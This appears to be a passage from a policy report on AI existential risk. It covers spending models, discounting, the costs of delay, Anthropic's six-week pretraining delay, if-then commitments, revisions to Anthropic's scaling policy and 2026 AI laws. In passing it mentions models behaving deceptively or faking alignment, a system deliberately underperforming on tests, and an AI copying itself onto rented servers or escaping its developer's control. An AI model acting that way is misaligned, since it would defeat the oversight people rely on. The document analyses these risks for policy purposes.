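Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applies the same figure of $10 million per life to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per person. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't rely on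 any view about future generations.

But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and a policy is worth only the part it removes. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% is worth $10,000 a person. A policy that changes nothing is worth nothing, even if the risk is 50%. Jones therefore models the risk that remains after spending as

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ⁿ]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, n is the number of years' worth of GDP spent, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case the risk is 1% over ten years, and φ and ξ are both one half. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

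| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people, as many as are alive today, also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied these inputs together, with risks between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With a risk of 0.1% and the other inputs at their baseline values, recommended spending is zero.

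These percentages are hard to reconcile with a life worth $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person but lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. In the equations, Jones appears to compare the effect of ten years' spending with the loss of only one year's consumption. Counting the cost in all ten years reduces the baseline recommendation to zero. Recommended spending then rises above zero only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and reaches 15.8% of GDP only when the risk is 10%. Jones calls $10 million conservative because it leaves out anything AI might add to people's lives, and a higher value would raise the recommendation. Even so, spending a tenth of GDP makes sense only to someone who accepts risk estimates close to those of the worried forecasters.

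The case for cheaper measures is much stronger. Removing 0.01 percentage points of risk is worth $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $340 billion in total. A $1 billion testing programme that achieved a hundredth of that reduction would be worth $3.4 billion. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, but the first few billion dollars probably do far more good than Jones's formula implies, because so little has been spent on the problem that some of the easy work must remain.

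*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a risk of around 1%. This estimate assumes that the economy will grow by 30% a year and that the payment removes the risk completely. It is therefore the most that society should pay for perfect protection, which no real policy offers.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

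Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of r a year, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)ᵗ today. Jones uses a rate of about 1%, which takes a tenth off the value of lives saved ten years from now. Growiec and Prettner use 3%, which takes off a quarter. Discounting only slightly weakens the case for preventing a disaster this decade, but it removes nearly all the weight of benefits in the distant future. At 3%, one life today counts for as much as 2.6 million lives in 500 years.

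One reason to discount money is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That is a poor reason to discount their lives. Another reason for discounting is that future people may never exist. This is sensible, but a discount rate of 3% a year on these grounds alone would imply a 95% chance of extinction within a century. The remaining reason is impatience, which many philosophers reject as a basis for public policy.

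Even without discounting, the future may be worth less than it seems. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, has argued that people who expect the risk of extinction to stay high should put *less* value on reducing it today. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to v/r. The gain is v, however high r is, because the risk returns in the next century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a whole century if r is 1%, but only a fiftieth of a century if r is 50%.

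People who want to protect the far future usually reply that the risk will fall. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to endanger itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. If the risk drops to 0.1% per century after this one, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one, so cutting today's risk by one percentage point adds about ten centuries to its expected future. Thorstad doubts that the drop will be steep enough or last long enough. AI could plausibly lower the risk or keep it high, since well-aligned systems might guard against other dangers, but each new generation of systems might bring its own.

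Thorstad's argument is a good reply to anyone who says that trillions of future lives make AI safety more important than everything else. It doesn't affect Jones's calculation, which leaves future people out.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected values can lead to absurd conclusions when the stakes have no limit. Suppose somebody claims their project has a one in ten trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ future lives. The expected gain is ten million lives, so the project appears to beat one that would certainly save a million people now. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such reasoning persuades people that extinction should always be everybody's top priority. They add that even a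 1% risk to the billions of people now alive would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

A government that ignored every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million, would ignore 10,000 separate dangers of one in two million each, even though together they add up to 0.5%. A more sensible rule would be to demand evidence that a project helps more than it harms. Nobody could know whether the one-in-ten-trillion project makes disaster less likely or more likely, so there is no reason to fund it.

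The objection that this reasoning is a Pascal's wager applies only weakly to the main dispute about AI. Homeowners insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any year, and nobody calls that a Pascal's wager. Jones's model also puts a finite value on the lives of living people, and its optimal spending falls to zero when the risk is low enough, so it can't be used to justify every precaution.

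Small probabilities are a bigger problem for individual projects. Gowers supports a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, and notes that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average. The multiplication is right, but nobody has evidence that one institute could reduce the risk that much. A small institute would still be excellent value if it achieved a thousandth of that, saving 8,000 lives on average, but it would be a waste of talent if it achieved only a billionth.

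### What delay costs people alive today

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if people have 40 years left and would live another 400 if all went well, developing superintelligence would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of death was below 90%. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026),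 which means moving quickly to AGI, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

Longer lives matter far more to this argument than greater wealth. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones in which explosive growth is worth an existential risk only if people expect to live much longer or if extra money stays unusually valuable to them as they get richer.

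Governments are mostly choosing whether to proceed now or somewhat later, although the comparison with surgery makes the choice sound like now or never. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of those alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, only about that share of existing people would die because of a one-year wait. The wait is therefore in existing people's interest if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Pausing just before deployment may be too late, since a misaligned system could escape while its developer was still using it internally.

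Whether a year's delay removes that much risk depends on what researchers do with the year. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the weak models of the time. They can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) shows that whether a regulator can limit both risk and delay depends on how productive safety research is. The main scenario is an 18-month sprint from automated coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. The regulator promises to keep the risk below about 1% a month and to finish no more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. Without protection the final system would be 57 times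 too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total is about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available (the 18-month sprint plus the 12-month delay). If research is half as productive, it takes 34 months and the regulator must break one of the promises.

In one version where both promises hold, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. That trade would be well worth making, but the 75% and the productivity figure are both judgements rather than measurements.

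Delay can add risk. Gan distinguishes two dangers: that of having a system in use, which builds up every month, and that of moving to a stronger system, which doesn't depend on how fast the move is made. A slowdown without extra safety research spreads the same steps over more months, so the total risk rises. For a similar reason, Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that it may be best to speed up growth and get through the time of perils sooner.

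### The chance that a policy comes too late

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. A simple formula shows how much this slowness matters. Suppose that dangerous AI hasn't arrived yet and has the same chance of arriving in every month until it does. At a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). That chance is one half at the median date M, so λ = (ln 2)/M. If a policy has a lead time of L years between the decision and its taking effect, the chance that the danger comes first is

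1 − 2^(−L/M)

| Median arrival | Lead time of 1 month | Lead time of 1.6 years | Lead time of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 6% | 67% | 88% |
| 7 years away | 0.8% | 15% | 26% |
| 24 years away | 0.2% | 5% | 8% |

The European Union took roughly three years to pass its AI Act, but the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with little setup time. For someone whose median forecast is one year, a government that can act in a month instead of 1.6 years cuts the chance of being too late from 67% to 6%. Someone with a 24-year median gains only about four percentage points from the same speedup, and might reasonably prefer to wait for a better law.

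A government that is unsure of the date should calculate the chance of being too late for each plausible date, then average those chances. If medians of 1, 7 and 24 years seem equally plausible and the lead time is 1.6 years, the chances are 67%, 15% and 5%. Their average is 29%, most of which comes from the earliest date. Putting the average median of about 11 years into the formula would give 10%, which is too low.

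The formula assumes a constant rate, but most forecasters expect the chance of arrival to grow as AI improves, so it probably overstates the near-term danger for people with late medians. It also gives only the chance of arrival. If one arrival in five led to a loss of control, as in the earlier example, the 67% chance of arrival would become a 13% chance of losing control to a system that arrived before the policy took effect.

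### Planning for early or late dates

Some forecasters plan mainly for the danger arriving early, even if they think it more likely to arrive later. Work that matters only if the danger is 20 years away can often be put off for a year, which isn't true of work that matters if it is one year away. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown.

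Others focus on later dates because they can do more to reduce the danger if it arrives then. A new university department, for example, would come too late to help if the danger were a year away, but over 20 years it could train most of the field. The right choice depends on how likely each date is and how much a policy would help if that date were correct.

Suppose emergency powers would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if the danger comes early and by 0.5 points if it comes late, while a new research institute would cut it by 3 points if the danger comes late and not at all if it comes early. The institute is the better choice unless the chance that the danger comes early is above about 38%. Two officials who agree on everything except whether that chance is 30% or 45% should therefore choose different options.

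Some preparation is useful whether governments act now or wait. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. Governments could build these tools before agreeing on when to slow down, and any later decision to do so could then take effect sooner. But they have to start early, because a tool that takes two years to build won't help in a crisis next year.

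### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The company would use the delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

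The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure. Lifland reports a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which the team thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and AI systems can spend the six weeks finding better methods, so the postponed run should start from a stronger position than it would have in November.

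Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. This would probably do more than its other promise, though it sounds like a smaller concession, because it applies to every new model. Lifland's team expects that, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), who are not part of the team, ran its latest forecasting model for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

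Postponing the danger by a few days has the same effect in the lead-time formula as passing a law a few days sooner. With a one-year median and a lead time of 1.6 years, postponing the danger by two and a half days lowers the chance that the law comes too late from 67.0% to 66.9%. Postponing it by 126 days lowers that chance to 58%.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors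 didn't seem alarmed, though share prices move for many reasons.

A short delay also does little harm to everyone else. By the earlier calculation, postponing superintelligence by two and a half days would lead to the deaths of at most 0.005% of existing people, so it is worthwhile if the six weeks of safety work cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.005 percentage points. Better protection against theft could easily achieve that if it stopped a reckless rival from getting the model. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing, before training starts, which security and alignment standards the model had failed to meet in November and what had changed by January.

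## Writing policy for an uncertain date

Anthropic could choose a six-week delay without knowing when dangerous AI will arrive, because such a short delay makes sense under almost any forecast. Licensing laws, treaties and limits on training are far more burdensome, and the case for them depends heavily on the date. Serious forecasts of that date range from 2027 to the second half of the century. A government can plan for one date, or look for a policy that would work acceptably whichever date is right.

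### Testing a policy against many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a method for finding such policies, called robust decision-making. Analysts start with the available policies, the unknown facts and the different ways people would judge the results. A computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each pairing one policy with one possible future. The analysts pick a promising policy, search for futures in which it does badly, redesign it and search again. They keep futures that seem far-fetched, since leaving out one that matters does more harm than including an impossible one. They end up with a policy that does reasonably well in most futures and a list of the futures in which it doesn't, so ministers know what risks they are taking.

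The method compares policies by their regret. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss from the best policy for that future. The table below uses made-up losses, from 0 (no loss) to 100 (the worst outcome). Under the trigger rule, a government pays for testing now and imposes limits only if tests or incidents show danger.

| Policy | Late danger (80%) | Early danger with warning (15%) | Early danger without warning (5%) | Expected loss | Largest regret |
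|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 60 | 100 | 14 | 70 |
| Trigger rule | 2 | 10 | 90 | 7.6 | 60 |
| Strict limits now | 20 | 15 | 30 | 19.75 | 20 |

The trigger rule has the lowest expected loss, at 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 7.6. Strict limits have the highest, because they sacrifice many of AI's benefits in the most likely future, but they have the smallest worst-case regret. If danger comes early and without warning, a government with a trigger rule loses 90 when it could have lost 30, a regret of 60. With strict limits, regret never exceeds 20.

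The two criteria disagree because only expected loss uses the probabilities. If danger comes without warning, strict limits lose 60 points fewer than the trigger rule, but at a 5% chance that lowers expected loss by only 3 points. If the danger comes late, they lose 18 points more, which at an 80% chance raises expected loss by 14.4 points. Someone who looks only at the largest regret compares 60 for the trigger rule with 20 for strict limits, and would choose strict limits even if the chance of danger without warning were one in a million.

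Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed this rule, knew that it could give absurd results when a terrible outcome is very unlikely. Lempert and colleagues mention other flaws he described, including that the rule gives a view held by one person as much weight as one held by a thousand. In a debate on AI, a single pessimist could determine which policy is chosen by adding a column to the table for a frightening enough scenario. Expected loss has the opposite problem, since it depends on a 5% probability that nobody can justify.

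Strict limits have a lower expected loss than the trigger rule only when the chance of early danger without warning is above 21%, rather than the 5% assumed here, if the other two futures keep their ratio of 80 to 15. Ministers can debate whether the chance is above or below about a fifth, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number. By a similar calculation, having no rule is better than the trigger rule only for someone more than 95% sure that the danger is late.

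The table also shows where the trigger rule needs improvement. Suppose the government adds permanent protections, such as better security against theft and a rehearsed power to shut down data centres, and the losses become 6, 9 and 45. The expected loss rises slightly, to 8.4, but the largest regret falls from 60 to 15, which is lower than under strict limits. It is unclear whether real protections would help that much, but officials would spend their time better looking for them than arguing over which criterion is correct.

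A policy that changes as evidence arrives is usually the best way to cope with many possible futures, but Lempert and colleagues warn that politicians can pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice. A trigger rule has to be much more specific than a promise to "act when the evidence is clear", which doesn't commit anybody to anything.

### What an if-then commitment contains

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, explains the most common kind of trigger rule in AI policy. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model until they are. Whoever writes such a rule has to specify what to measure, what result triggers the rule, what happens next, and who decides.

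Karnofsky's main example is about misuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes a threshold closer to misalignment. Williams and Freund describe the policy after a major revision in February 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| | Help with biological weapons (Carnegie Endowment) | AI that automates AI research (Anthropic, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
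| Indicator | How well novices do, with the model's help, at safe laboratory tasks that resemble weapons work | How much the model speeds up AI progress |
| Threshold | A novice with, say, $50,000 and six months has over a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | The model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Response | Keep determined users from getting this help and terrorists from stealing the model, or don't deploy or even store it | Pursue the relevant goals in a published safety plan |
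| Who decides | The developer at first, with auditors and regulators later | The developer |

People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can accept the same commitment to adopt safeguards when it does. Those who expect it soon expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than testing. Lempert and colleagues give a similar example from construction, where a project's supporters and opponents may both agree to an environmental assessment if they believe its findings will decide whether the project goes ahead. A side that expects the other to ignore the findings has no reason to agree.

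Because safeguards take time to build, a commitment of this kind requires a forecast of the pace of progress, though not of the date. If a capability doubles every d months and the safeguards take L months to build, the threshold has to be the dangerous level divided by 2^(L/d). Suppose a system becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, and the safeguards take a year. If time horizons double every four months, the threshold should be an eighth of the dangerous level, or about 21 hours. If they double every seven months, it can be about 51 hours. By Naam's estimate, AI systems had a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

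Carnegie Endowment recommends a buffer for another reason. Tests are usually easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may still be dangerous. It also concedes that if-then commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. For example, a country that slowly hands its decisions to AI may never cross a threshold that could have been set in advance.

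### How thresholds fail

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and has since been frank about the policy's problems. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly. It could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the test results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end.

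Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards anyway, so the threshold worked inside the company. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade rivals and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made the case unpersuasive. Any government that plans to wait for a clear result will probably face the same difficulty.

Developers can also rewrite a threshold as they get close to it. Under Anthropic's old policy, the next threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February revision replaced this with the higher threshold in the table and dropped the requirement to explain. The new threshold includes a number but is still open to dispute. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving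 its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, but the threshold uses the pace of 2018–2024 as its baseline, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

The same revision dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. It also cited a RAND report for the claim that the highest standard of security against theft is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky led the revision. His Carnegie paper had warned that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low.

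Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. It also had an escape clause that Anthropic could use if competitors did not take similar precautions. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave a promise in the policy that the company won't keep, though they worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also welcomed the honesty, but thought the company was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable.

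Some rewriting is healthy, because the science of testing is young and early thresholds were bound to contain mistakes. Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 2026, less than three years after the first version. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment when the same company runs the test, interprets the result and pays for the response. Giving the decision to a regulator would reduce this conflict of interest, but a bad threshold in a statute could take years to fix.

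Governments and the public also shift their red lines. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical rule, written in 2020, that called for a pause once AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. A defender of continued development could reply that the rule was too broad, since one odd laboratory result would stop all development. But someone who would have signed it in 2020 should be able to explain what they have since learned that makes the behaviour less worrying.

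In the table's third future, danger arrives before anybody sees a threshold crossed. This could happen if a company uses a system internally for months before outsiders test it, if the system recognises a test and deliberately does badly, or if nobody thought to test for the ability that turned out to matter. The computing power used to train a system is a crude indicator of what it can do, but it doesn't depend on how the system behaves when tested. A sensible rule could therefore use computing power to decide which systems get close attention, and capability tests to decide what happens next.

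Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing policy, such as AI doing more than half of AI research or completing software projects that take several weeks. They are wary of tripwires that set off a response automatically, because the right threshold or response is hard to specify in advance. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that researchers had expected to stay difficult for years, but policy hardly changed.

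That caution is reasonable, but a review with no deadline could easily use up the time the trigger was meant to provide. One compromise is for limits to take effect automatically 30 days after a model crosses the threshold, unless a named official publishes reasons for stopping them. A false alarm would then waste a month's work and cause some embarrassment, but a committee couldn't block the response to a real one by failing to act.

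### Official assessments of the risk

A 2022 U.S. law already requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The report must also forecast, in both words and numbers, whether the risk will change significantly within ten years.

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at RAND put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 0.0067% a year, or about once in 15,000 years. They gave no probability for AI, calling the likelihood "deeply uncertain". They argued that the evidence was too sparse to support a number from any source, and that ranking such different threats by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they described how each catastrophe could unfold and where people might intervene.

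That is a fair reason not to publish a single figure, but a poor reason to leave out the experts' disagreement. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues reported that estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80%. The 2022 forecasting tournament had already produced a comparable range for AI, and including it would have shown Congress how much informed people disagree. The law requires a new report only every ten years, so the next one isn't due until December 2033, long after the dates that worry many forecasters.

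Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Most published forecasts of AI catastrophe are above that likelihood threshold. Even if progress is slow, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, or roughly one in 5,600 a year. The two-year limit is the problem, because a danger expected in 2029 would enter the assessment only in 2027, when the government might have time to write a plan but not to train the people who would carry it out.

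Ranking risks by likelihood can also produce a plan for the wrong event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for people spreading a disease before they had symptoms, which is how COVID-19 often spread.

One proposal is to start from what a government must be able to do. For example, officials could imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented servers, and ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to shut the servers down. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is. A pilot study tested 13 possible capabilities against scenarios that varied as widely as possible. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, from avoiding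 regret to insuring against the worst case. Governments seemed less ready for loss of control than for biological or cyber attacks.

At most two people rated each capability, so the rankings are only a demonstration. But if a larger panel got the same result, governments could start on the top items before settling the probabilities or how much risk to accept.

### The laws and bills of 2026

Most recent laws make companies disclose what they know about the risk but let them decide how much is acceptable. The EU's AI Act goes further. Companies can show that they comply by following its 2025 code of practice, which requires them to always assess four risks, including loss of control. The code also requires them to estimate when they will build a model in the next risk category, which few official measures do.

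The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the requirements in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers Illinois. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The Prime Minister's Office presents the British proposal in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

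Few of these measures state a forecast, but each works only if certain things are true about the danger.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What has to be true for it to work | Evidence it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force, with power to restrict or recall models since August | Companies can recognise a growing risk of losing control | Companies' risk reports and their dates for reaching the next risk category |
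| California, SB 53 | In force | Smaller incidents come first, and a response can wait for weeks | Safety frameworks, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Smaller incidents come first, but days matter | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | The worst danger comes after audits start in 2028 | Yearly independent audits |
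| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Officials can spot a dangerous model without binding federal safety standards | Government evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The danger begins at release, and tests can reveal it beforehand | An official decision on each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | At least 18 months remain before most measures are needed | Reports from government evaluators inside companies |
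| UK's "Manchester Compact" | Proposed for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Rival countries have time to negotiate and reason to comply | Disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks |

The state laws impose a small enough burden to be worthwhile under almost any forecast. They would help if danger came early but with warning, because incident reports could reach officials in time for them to act, but they would do little if it came without warning. They would also improve later forecasts, since researchers could count incidents across companies instead of relying on what each company chooses to announce.

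The SAFE AI Act is the best match for the danger in *AI 2027*, where the fatal decisions concern a system the company uses internally. The bill would put evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then. If they are right, the bill's most useful provisions are the ones that could start early.

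None of the three federal proposals is law, and RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The study asked 24 US experts in early 2025 to evaluate 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts were not very optimistic that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. Their answers predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

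The median expert and the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction cited the EU's new powers and Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

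These forecasts also predate the disclosures of summer 2026, so the panel might now give earlier dates. Even so, a restriction on release would not have stopped Agent-4, because OpenBrain lost control of it without releasing it. Governments could meet the panel's condition in 2028 and still have no authority over the systems that worry Christiano most.

### Strict limits or resilience

Supporters of precautionary limits want governments to restrict the most dangerous AI development before there is proof that it will end badly. Supporters of resilience would put most of the effort into containing harm and recovering from it, through backup systems, stronger computer security and trained emergency teams. Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, and Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive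 national AI strategy.

Governments and institutions can build resilience without knowing when a catastrophe will happen or what will cause it. A hospital that can run without its computers is safer from a rogue AI system, a criminal gang and a faulty software update. But recovery requires survivors who still control their institutions. When Willis and colleagues listed ways to reduce six kinds of catastrophe, they suggested "response and recovery" measures for nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For AI, they wrote that response and recovery was not applicable because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues would call that defeatist, since officials can rehearse particular scenarios. Rehearsals would help a government catch an escaped system early, but probably not defeat one that had already become stronger than the government.

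The usual argument for precaution is that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If dangerous AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the result could be a catastrophe. If it arrives in 2050, a country that prepared early still has its experts and testing laboratories. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this but list harms that the argument leaves out. Rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open models and hold back AI tools that would help defenders. They can also deter people from attempting inventions, and nobody can count those losses. Taken far enough, the argument for precaution would justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

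These objections are much stronger against limits than against preparation. A government that hires 200 people to test AI systems hardly restricts anyone. A cap on training would affect an industry whose capital spending, according to Martin, could reach 2.5% of US GDP next year. Supporters of limits can reply that a government can lift a cap that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall a system that has copied itself around the world. They can also ask for something milder than a ban, such as "pacing", which Martin explains is meant to slow development just enough for safeguards to catch up, partly because many in the industry think somebody will eventually build the technology anyway.

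Sarma and colleagues suggest timing each kind of policy separately. Security measures should be timed for the earlier plausible dates, because being caught without them would do far more harm than building them too soon. Support for workers can wait until job losses show up in the data, if governments have already built the systems to pay it. Research funding should continue whatever the forecasts show, because laboratories and careers take years to build and stopping and restarting is wasteful.

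This sorting still leaves the hardest case, a burdensome limit that would help mainly if danger came early and without warning. A legislature could pass such a limit with an expiry date. For example, it could forbid companies from letting an AI system design its successor without outside checks, and have the ban lapse after two years unless legislators renewed it. If the danger turned out to be late, the ban would then do less harm than a permanent one. But choosing the expiry date requires a guess about when the danger will come, and legislators would have to decide whether to renew the ban after two quiet years, which are weak evidence that it was unnecessary.
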